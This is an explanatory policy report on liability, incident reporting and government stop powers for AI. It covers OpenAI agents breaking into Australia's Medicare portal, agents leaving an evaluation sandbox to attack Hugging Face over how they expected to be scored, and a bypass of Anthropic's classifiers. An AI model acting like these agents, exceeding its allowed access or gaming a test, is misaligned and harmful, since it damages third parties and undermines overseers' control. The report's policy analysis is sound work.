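Suppose an owner has $1 billion in assets and runs a system with a 2 percent chance of causing $10 billion of harm. For $50 million, the owner could cut the chance to 1 percent. This precaution would lower the expected harm from $200 million to $100 million, so society would gain $100 million from spending $50 million. Under the Hand test, an owner who refuses to spend the money is careless.

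The owner, however, can lose no more than the $1 billion it has, so even if it is liable for all the harm, its expected loss is $20 million without the precaution and $10 million with it. Spending $50 million would save it only $10 million, so it has no financial reason to take the precaution, and the risk stays at 2 percent. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by Steven Shavell. Under strict liability, where the owner pays however careful it was, this owner would need $5 billion in assets before the precaution paid for itself.

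A negligence rule gives the owner slightly more incentive to take the precaution. An owner that takes it has met its duty of care and owes nothing if disaster strikes anyway, so it saves the whole $20 million. That is still less than the precaution's $50 million cost, but the assets an owner would need for the precaution to be worthwhile fall to $2.5 billion.

The usual solution is compulsory insurance. If the owner must buy cover for the full $10 billion, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out, the premium is $200 million without the precaution and $100 million with it, so the owner invests in the precaution. But this works only if the insurer can check that the precaution is in place. If it can't, it charges $200 million either way, and the owner saves nothing by being careful. The owner would then have less reason to be careful than if it were uninsured and stood to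 lose its own $1 billion.

An owner who couldn't pay for a disaster may still be able to pay a fine for skipping the precaution. The precaution costs the owner $40 million more than it saves the owner, so a fine above $40 million would be enough to make the owner invest if the regulator always caught the violation. If the regulator caught it half the time, the fine would have to exceed $80 million.

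| Rule | Owner's expected cost without the precaution | Owner's expected cost with it | Does the owner invest? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability, owner able to pay all $10 billion | $200 million | $150 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, $1 billion in assets | $20 million | $60 million | No |
| Negligence, $1 billion in assets | $20 million | $50 million | No |
| Full insurance, insurer can check the precaution | $200 million | $150 million | Yes |
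| Full insurance, insurer cannot check | $200 million | $250 million | No |
| Strict liability, $1 billion in assets, certain fine of $60 million | $80 million | $60 million | Yes |

In this example, the American state penalties are far too low, since even a certain fine of $1 million would not change the owner's decision. The European maximum would be high enough for a company with annual turnover above roughly $1.3 billion, provided that the law required the precaution. The main weakness of fines before harm is that the regulator has to know which precautions matter, whereas the great attraction of liability was that it left this to the owner.

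Insurers have little history from which to price a rare disaster, and one flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act, operators of large reactors must carry private insurance, currently $500 million per site, and all of them contribute if an accident costs more. The Act also caps their total liability, so the public still bears the cost of the worst accidents. AI developers could pool their risks in the same way, but if the pool included every developer, someone would again have to check who was being careless.

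Gabriel Weil, a law professor, suggested in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts add punitive damages when a system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The damages would reflect the catastrophe, not just the small harm. The developer would pay while it still had the money, and the court would not need to identify the right precaution in advance. But the court would have to estimate how close the harm came to being a catastrophe, and experts' estimates would differ by large factors.

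Most leading developers are not in the position of the owner in the example. Anthropic was aiming for a stock-market valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. A company of that size could survive a $10 billion judgment. The problem applies to smaller developers and operators, and to disasters so large that nobody could pay for them.

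### Whether strict liability leads owners to disown their systems

Strict liability appeals to people who think developers should bear all the risks they create, but it could also give an owner a reason to get rid of a system. If the system in the example earns its owner $15 million a year but exposes the owner to $20 million a year in expected damages under strict liability, the owner would be better off without it. The owner could safely shut it down, but could also sell it to a shell company with no assets, or give it the keys to its own wallet and abandon it. In either of those cases, expected harm to the public would remain at $200 million or rise, since nobody would be watching the system any more.

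A negligence rule creates less of this pressure, because a careful owner can keep the system and owe nothing. But a careless owner still has a reason to try to escape liability.

Laws in other industries make it harder for owners to escape liability by selling, going bankrupt or disappearing. Under US law on hazardous waste, a company that owned a site when the waste was dumped can still be liable after selling it. In 1986, the Supreme Court held in *Midlantic* that a bankrupt company's trustee could not abandon contaminated property in disregard of laws protecting public health. Oil drillers often have to post a bond before they start so that the state can pay to plug the well if they disappear, but the bonds are frequently too small.

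A similar rule for AI would keep the last known owner liable for a system until the owner had verifiably shut it down or transferred it to someone able to pay. California's autonomy statute already helps because it applies to anyone who "developed" the system, and developers remain covered even if they give the system away. Requiring a bond would also keep money available to pay claims. Neither measure would deter people who release an agent anonymously because they want it to have no owner. Developers will rarely want to disown a system that earns them a lot of money, so the danger is greatest with systems that earn little and could do a lot of damage.

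### The Medicare portal

On June 18, 2026 (early on June 19 in Canberra), an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government had to deal with an overseas owner. The agent was researching public spending on medicines as part of an internal evaluation, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from a health research institute, it turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

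The agent got the server to carry out its instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and wrote a small test file to the server, according to an email OpenAI later sent the government, reproduced in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. Ministers described the direct impact as minor.

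#### Eighty-four days to an email

Nobody in the Australian government noticed the break-in. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered it on August 11 while reviewing billions of agent runs after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI waited until September 10 to email a public inbox where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, receives security tips. Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a week before the government received formal notice.

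Australia also lost some time. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence service, on September 15. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived, and he made it public on September 24.

A reporting law would have shortened only part of this delay. If the law had used New York's deadline of 72 hours after discovery and defined "incident" broadly enough to include the break-in, the notice would have arrived in mid-August, but the eight weeks before OpenAI knew about the break-in would have remained. The government also depended on OpenAI to look for the incident, and a rule that punished companies for what they found could lead them to search less. To address this problem, the government's review recommended that officials explore protections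 for companies that disclose incidents promptly.

#### The hearing and the missing penalty

Albanese complained to Altman directly, and OpenAI apologised on September 29. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later apologised to a parliamentary inquiry into AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that in October OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a law requiring them to report break-ins by their agents. Without such a law, the companies decide for themselves whether to disclose these break-ins.

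OpenAI had paid no known penalty by the start of December 2026. In September, the government said its inquiry would consider criminal charges, but the Guardian reported in November that the company would not face any. When a journalist asked Albanese whether this was because OpenAI had broken no law, he did not answer directly. It was unclear whether the access was illegal at the time, according to Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), which cited AP.

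Proving intent was probably a bigger obstacle to prosecution than distance. Australia's computer offences can apply to conduct abroad that has results in Australia, and OpenAI answered the government's calls and sent an executive to parliament. But the offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. Prosecutors can attribute intent to a company whose culture tolerated the conduct, but such tolerance would have been hard to show for an episode OpenAI discovered two months after it happened.

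On November 10, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a model causes harm and the company behind it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Cases would then depend on what precautions the company took rather than what anyone there intended. Tony Burke, the Home Affairs minister, said nobody should be able to plead ignorance of the danger. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024.

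Australia's government has agreed only to consider criminal penalties, although some headlines announced that it would impose them. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published recommendations create no reporting duty and set no start date. Legislation due in parliament in 2027 would let a planned regulator fine companies and have models independently tested. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, doubts that fines would work on companies this rich and wants the people who run them to be criminally liable.

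A government can have more trouble holding a foreign owner responsible if the owner has no business in its country and ignores its emails. The EU requires most foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU before selling a general-purpose model there. Australia could add the same requirement to the rules it is planning for companies that want to operate advanced AI in the country, but an owner with no interest in the Australian market would have little reason to comply.

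### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The US government has begun with consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on September 30. The inquiry includes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR, which had investigated incidents for both companies. Reuters called it the first official US enforcement action over rogue AI agents, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

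On October 14, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for information, each more than 50 pages long. It wants documents on safety incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC could use the marketing materials to argue that a company promised customers more control over its agents than it had. That case would fit consumer law more easily than one based on the break-ins, whose direct victims were a software company and government agencies, and it would not require proof that anyone intended an attack.

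Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has said that companies must answer for harm their chatbots cause. He also said that the logs showed systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. This is hard to reconcile with the July attack, in which the agents went well beyond their instructions. But his interpretation would make it easier to blame the companies, because they wrote the instructions.

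The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) notes that FTC investigations can end in civil penalties. But for a first breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, the agency usually obtains an order, and can seek penalties if the company later violates it. The order could require a developer to maintain specific safeguards for years, which may do more to keep agents under control than a single penalty.

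The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, the day the company's application to sell shares became public, and sent similar demands to people at other AI companies. Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. As of November 4, the FTC had not announced formal action against the companies or accused them of breaking the law.

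## Legal powers to order a system slowed or stopped

A stop order is a binding government instruction to restrict, slow, suspend or shut down a system. It has to work within hours or days, whereas lawsuits and fines take months or years to change an owner's behaviour. According to Perez, no American law written for AI lets an official halt a system that is already running. A few foreign laws do, but they leave out much of what the official would need to know.

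### Four questions about stopping a machine

Perez asks four questions about any power to stop a machine. What can someone technically stop, and with what side effects? Who may order it? What evidence justifies the order? And whose knowledge counts when people disagree about the evidence?

An escalator's red button stops the steps, anyone present may press it, and a bystander needs no expertise to see when somebody is caught. Even this simple arrangement can fail. At a station near Boston in February 2026, riders passed a trapped man for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee pressed the button. He died ten days later.

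AI agents make all four questions harder, starting with what to stop. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an agent: the model, the connections to the agent's tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips in those servers, and the power supply. Different companies usually control these six places. If a company cuts off one tool, the agent may find another. If a host shuts down the program's server, someone can restart the program elsewhere, because the model still answers requests. Interrupting the agent at any of these places also doesn't reverse payments or recall messages it has already sent.

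### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed current American proposal is the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI said its models had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would empower the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue stop orders, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA.

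#### Which systems and companies it covers

The bill covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to a company that runs such a system, offers it to others through an interface or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

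Read literally, the revenue test means that a new model would create no duties for its owner until the January after it goes on sale, at the earliest, because it earned nothing the year before. Leading developers replace their models every few months, so many of the newest systems would not be covered. Officials would more likely count a company's earlier models as the same technology, though the bill doesn't require this. The Secretary could also fix the problem by rule, since the bill requires the department to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

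#### What the owner must be able to stop

Owners would have to keep the technical ability to shut the system down, stop inference (running the model to produce output), cut off users' access, and suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider graduated measures for credible risks, matched to how severe and urgent the risk is. A company might slow the model down, limit its computing power, switch off one capability, or move customers to an earlier version before shutting the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

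These abilities all apply to systems that the owner runs. Perez points out that an order would go to the company operating the technology, not to the cloud provider that hosts the program of a customer's agent. The bill also works poorly for developers that publish their models' weights, because they could not stop inference on other people's computers even if the Secretary ordered them to.

#### What justifies an order

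The Secretary could issue an order only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
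- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last of these is much broader than its name suggests. People usually say control of a system is lost when nobody can regain it without enormous expense or disruption. Under the bill, an agent that its owner could switch off in a minute might still qualify, for example if it loosened its own safety restrictions without permission. This breadth lets officials act before anyone gets hurt, but it also gives them a lot of discretion. The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

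#### Whose knowledge counts

A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. If it received an order, it would have to preserve the system's weights and telemetry (its automatic activity records), notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then have to verify compliance by audit, telemetry, inspection or some other forensic review.

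Officials could confirm that a system was off without relying on the company's word, though they would depend much more on the company to tell them that something had gone wrong. The Secretary could issue subpoenas and open investigations, but the bill gives victims and outside researchers no formal way to request an order.

A company would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to keep obeying the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the petition would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

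The bill sets penalties of up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company that defied an emergency order for 50 days could owe $1 billion, far more than the state penalties for failing to report an incident. An order would have no expiry date, and the bill has no procedure for deciding when a system may run again.

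### Applying the bill to the Hugging Face attack

If the bill had been law when OpenAI's agents reached the internet on July 8, 2026, it would have covered OpenAI only if the company met the $500 million revenue test. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran a small share of the agents, first went on sale in 2026 and so had no revenue in 2025. OpenAI would have passed the test easily if officials counted its earlier models.

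It is less clear whether the law would have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the agents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes covered systems as those that companies offer to third parties, but the bill's text is broader. A company must offer a system to others to be covered, but whether a particular system counts depends only on the cost of its computing. OpenAI could therefore have been covered because of a product it sold, and then owed duties for an expensive model it had not released. A court might disagree, because some of the duties refer to "such technology", which could mean only the product that brought the company under the law. Even then, excluding the unreleased model would not have put the whole incident outside the law, because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

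The exclusion for testing is a bigger obstacle. A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". ExploitGym was a structured test, and the agents attacked Hugging Face because of how they thought OpenAI would score it. An official could argue that the test ended when the agents left the sandbox, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and OpenAI did not control the public internet or Hugging Face's servers. But the exclusion also applies to "other structured testing", which the bill neither defines nor limits to controlled environments. OpenAI would therefore have had the better argument on the text, and the bill would probably not have covered the attack, even though its sponsors introduced it in response.

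The exclusion would probably also cover the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal, which happened during an internal evaluation. The testing exception in California's SB 53 is narrower. Congress could solve the problem more directly by ending the exclusion as soon as a test affects computers or people outside it.

#### What an order could have changed

With that amendment, the attack would have counted as a loss-of-control scenario, since OpenAI had not intended its agents to investigate a scorer by breaking into another company. The department still could not have stopped it, because nobody knew whose agents they were until July 20, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. The reporting deadline would not have helped either, because even if the reporting period had started on July 5, when OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken over an internal service, the report would not have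 been due until July 20.

An order could have been useful afterwards. If officials had checked the shutdown themselves, they might have caught the version of the model that OpenAI left running until July 29. If the Secretary had ordered a full shutdown on July 20 and treated the nine-day delay as a violation, OpenAI would have faced a penalty of up to $180 million.

The requirement to keep a shutdown capability would have changed nothing, because OpenAI already had one and its on-call staff saw no need to use it when the first alert came in June.

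### Stop provisions in other countries

The European Union, South Korea, Vietnam and China all have binding rules on stopping AI systems or services. This table is based on Perez's account of those rules.

| Law | Who can order or carry out the stop | Whom it binds | Trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing a high-risk system | The provider, which must build in a way to stop it | The overseer's judgment |
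| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The company using a high-risk system | That same company, which must suspend its use | Reason to think the system presents a risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | A national market-surveillance authority | The company responsible for the system | A finding that the system breaks the rules |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | Providers of general-purpose models | The Commission's view that it is necessary |
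| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | Developers, providers and users | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
| South Korea, Framework Act on AI | The Minister of Science and ICT | AI businesses | A breach of safety duties, after an investigation |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | State agencies; developers and providers must also act themselves | Developers and providers | A serious incident |
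| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Regulators | Service providers | Refusal to make corrections, or serious circumstances |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Regulators; providers must also act themselves | Providers of human-like AI services | A major security threat for providers; refusal to make corrections for regulators |

#### The European Union

Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring an off switch. Providers of high-risk systems must include a "stop" button or something similar that halts the system in a safe state. These duties take effect later than those for general-purpose models. No public authority may press the button. An authority that finds a system in breach under Article 79 must first give the company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it, and acts itself only if the company fails to do so.

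Another weakness of the Act is that the company that notices a problem may not be the one that can fix it. An operator that sees a risk must suspend its own use and tell the provider and the authorities, but the system keeps running for everyone else. If another company puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it, that company usually becomes the legal provider. The original developer must then give it cooperation and technical access, but the main duty to act may fall on a company that can't shut down the underlying model.

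Article 93 gives the Commission a more direct power to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. However, this power concerns a model's availability on the market, so it would have been of little use against most of the agents in the July attack, which ran on a model that was not for sale.

#### South Korea, Vietnam and China

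South Korea lets any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown when a system threatens someone's life or body, and whoever receives the demand must comply unless they have good cause not to. An agent stealing code or money would not ordinarily meet that condition. The government can also only recommend that developers build a shutdown function, so a company might be ordered to use one it doesn't have. The country's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets a minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

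Perez considers Vietnam's the most complete national law. In a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and tell the authorities. State agencies can demand a suspension, recall or reassessment without waiting for the company to fail. For systems already running when the law took effect in March 2026, the authorities can also act before any incident if there is a risk of serious harm.

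China's rules focus more on controlling information. Under the 2023 measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, and regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections. The 2026 measures on human-like AI go a little further, requiring a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit the service's functions or stop it, and to keep the relevant records.

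#### Restarting

None of these laws sets out who may allow a stopped system to run again, or on what evidence. Europe's "safe state" describes how a system should stop, and China's record-keeping duty would help investigators work out what happened, but neither provides a test for when the danger has passed. Anthropic restored the two models covered by the June ban in stages after fixing a specific weakness, with no AI law to guide the process.

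Without a rule for when a stopped system can restart, a company losing money every day has reason to declare the problem solved, and an official who would be blamed for a second incident has reason to keep the system off. Perez proposes a time limit that officials could extend only by presenting new evidence, which would at least force both sides to explain their positions.

### How common stopping powers are

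Perez examined forty laws, international agreements, technical standards and corporate policies whose main purpose is to govern AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to make stopping possible. They are the EU AI Act, both South Korean laws, the Vietnamese law, both sets of Chinese measures and California's AI Transparency Act.

California's law requires a stop only in a loose sense. If a customer alters a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke the customer's licence within 96 hours of learning of the change. The customer must then stop using the system, but it keeps running everywhere else. By Perez's count, only the EU Act, South Korea's older law and Vietnam's law deal with stopping a system in operation. None of the forty covers the chips, the power supply or the servers that run a customer's deployment.

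The developers' own policies do little to fill the gap. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks provide for delaying or halting development in some circumstances, and Google DeepMind's provides for withholding deployment, but none commits the company to building a mechanism for halting a model that is already running.

The ratio of seven to forty is less meaningful than it looks. Perez separately counts thirteen similar state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a stop. If they counted as one, the ratio would be seven to twenty-eight. He also leaves out laws for particular industries. Texas, for example, must suspend or restrict an automated vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle is not in safe operating condition. Governments therefore have more power over AI in cars than his survey shows. His main finding is more reliable for general-purpose agents, which don't belong to any one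 industry.

### What stops harmful systems in practice

To see who stops harmful AI, Perez used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of 1,480 reported harms and near-harms. He used 80 incidents to develop his method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently coded the other 1,400 for whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and what could have stopped it. Perez designed the coding scheme, fixed the rules for resolving disagreements in advance, and decided many of the difficult cases himself. He then removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

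In 972 of these, about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. Perez includes cases where the system was withdrawn after the harm was over. In 2016, for example, a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall, and the mall withdrew its robots within days.

People and institutions stopped the system in most of the other 241 cases. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76, government bodies ordered a stop in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut systems off in 34. An automatic cut-off inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch, stopped the system in only 32.

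#### Missing authority or missing technology

Perez also found that in 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone had the means to stop the system but did not use them. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126.

By contrast, in the 35 incidents in this group that involved agentic systems, the technology to stop the system was missing in 30 and the authority in only five. This only weakly supports the Kill Switch Act's requirement that owners keep a working means of shutdown, because Perez's definition of agentic includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots, and just six of the 30 incidents involved software agents. Only two incidents in the whole set involved a system that resisted being stopped. A Cruise robotaxi drove away from a police officer in 2022, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept raising a political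 subject despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

The database version Perez used also predates the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI had the technology and the authority but didn't know its agents were responsible.

#### How far to trust the coding

In 80 percent of incidents, the two language models agreed on what had stopped the system, and in 60 percent they agreed on what could have stopped it. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, especially when most answers are "nothing". On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 on the first question and 0.32 on the second. Perez also rechecked 24 incidents on which the models agreed, mostly hard ones, and changed the answer in five, so two models can evidently make the same mistake.

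The finding that authority was usually what was missing depends heavily on a rule Perez set for deepfakes and similar content. He classified these incidents as lacking legal authority because he thought the main thing missing was a duty to take the content down. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases, and Codex in 322. Someone who thought the main problem was that platforms can't reliably detect such content before it spreads would classify many of these incidents as technical.

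The 80 percent figure probably understates the share of dangerous systems that somebody stops. People report harms, so databases rarely include systems that operators quietly shut down before they caused any. Nobody knows how large the undercount is.

### Arguments about a government kill switch

In the press release *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), Rep. Ted Lieu said it was "imperative" that AI systems have a kill switch and that the federal government have clear authority to shut down rogue models. Supporters of his bill include the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, which campaign on the dangers of advanced AI. One supporter argues that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can actually shut them down. Another calls the bill "the braking system that lets American AI accelerate" and expects developers who can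 monitor and stop their agents to win customers from those who can't.

The argument about authority is stronger than the commercial one. A company can lose a great deal by shutting down a popular system, while much of the danger of leaving it on falls on other people, so somebody without a financial interest in the system should be able to overrule the company. The commercial argument is weaker because, if customers want agents that can be switched off, developers already have a reason to build them.

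Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that officials could misuse such a power and that a kill switch would set a false baseline of safety.

Parts of the bill support the worry about misuse. The Secretary could identify users as likely to break the law or a company's terms of service, and the company would need the ability to suspend them. After an incident, an emergency order could include such suspensions. An official who disliked a political group could try to have its accounts suspended, although the order would have to be proportionate to the incident and a court could review it. That review is less useful because a petition fails if it goes unanswered for five days and the order has no end date. Outsiders could also misuse the power. Perez warns that a system that obeys anyone who plausibly claims authority is easy to hijack, so companies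 would need a secure way to check that an order is real.

However, the government could still interfere if the bill were rejected. It used export-control law against Anthropic's models in June without publishing a specific national-security finding. A statute with defined triggers and a right of appeal could constrain officials more than that law did. Thierer's concern about misuse is therefore a better reason to add an expiry date and faster court review to the bill than to reject it.

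The July attack gives some support to his concern about a false sense of safety, because OpenAI could have passed a test of its off switch on any day that month. A switch on the owner's servers also wouldn't stop someone who had stolen the weights, or an agent that had copied itself elsewhere. These limits would be a reason not to require a switch by law mainly if regulators or customers took the switch as proof that a system was safe and neglected other precautions. Lieu doesn't seem to think a switch is enough, since he is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

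### Where the bills stood in December 2026

On September 16, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a quicker procedure that any one senator can block. The bill would have required a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but left companies to decide when to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). It would therefore have addressed the lack of shutdown technology without giving officials any new authority to order a stop.

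Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected because he feared a broad mandate would reach search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug-prescription analysis. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy rejected this as another delay. The Senate never voted on the merits. Paul's objection applies less to Lieu's bill, because its cost and revenue thresholds exclude most software companies.

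Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, had reported the day before that neither Kennedy's bill nor those of Senators Sanders and Hawley had a timetable for a vote. Sanders's bill, S. 5493, and its House companion, H.R. 10538, were still in committee in November. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the two bills would ban superintelligence, pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process was running, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison.

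H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. It had gained at least ten cosponsors since its introduction, including Florida Republican Anna Paulina Luna, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on November 18, wanted Congress to pass the bill before the session ended.

The FRONTIER Act would give a similar power to the Secretary of Commerce, so Congress would also have to choose which department gives the orders. As introduced, the bill would bar US states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan's proposed revision would let states keep stricter laws, and Lieu has said he would reject federal standards that prevent states from going further.

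Trump has threatened to become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won the midterms, but *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) notes that AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties might cooperate. As of December 4, AP still described the kill switch as an idea under discussion, not one that lawmakers had agreed on. Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

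## When the government overrides the owner

By December 2026, Congress had not given any official the power to stop an AI system, but the Trump administration had twice used older laws against one developer, Anthropic. In February and March, the Pentagon punished the company for refusing to lift two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two of its new models, and Anthropic withdrew them from everyone.

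Anthropic kept control of its models throughout both disputes. The disputes still matter for systems that do escape their owners' control, because a government facing a runaway agent and a slow or unwilling owner would probably turn to the same laws. They also show that a power to overrule owners doesn't always lead to tighter control of the system. Commerce wanted fewer people to have access to a dangerous capability, while the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to stop restricting its customer.

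Government pressure on an owner turns into control by degrees. A company that can refuse an official's request and lose only a contract is still in charge. If it needs approval before selling a model, it shares control with the approver. If it has to supply a version it considers unsafe, the government is making the most important decision about the system, even though the company still holds the weights and collects the revenue.

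### The June directive

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect requests involving hacking, biology or chemistry and divert them to a weaker model. Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of these safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

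After the government learned of Amazon's report, Anthropic received a letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's employees. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

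Export controls can apply to people inside the United States because the law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export to that person's country. The rule makes sense for an engineering firm that knows which of its staff may see a blueprint. When the government applied it at once to a product with hundreds of millions of users, the effect was the same as a recall.

#### Anthropic's objections

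Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had described the bypass only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The flaws were minor and already known, other companies' models could find them too, and nobody had shown that the bypass had caused harm. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly every new release. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in statute.

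Anthropic later reported that three less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was testing its own product, though anyone with access to the other models could check the results. The government never published its side, but it could have argued that the particular bugs mattered less than how quickly someone had got past a safeguard, since the safeguards were the only difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

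The directive's legal basis is also unclear, since Perez notes that it remains unpublished and its basis unstated. Commerce can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, and the 2018 export-control statute exempts most such decisions from ordinary court review. But the department had earlier advised companies that letting someone use software remotely, without giving them a copy, was not an export. Anthropic might have had grounds to challenge the directive, but it obeyed and negotiated, so no court considered the question.

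#### How the models came back

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised to give designated government partners earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, and to provide computing power for government research. It described these commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so it is unclear which, if any, were conditions for lifting the ban.

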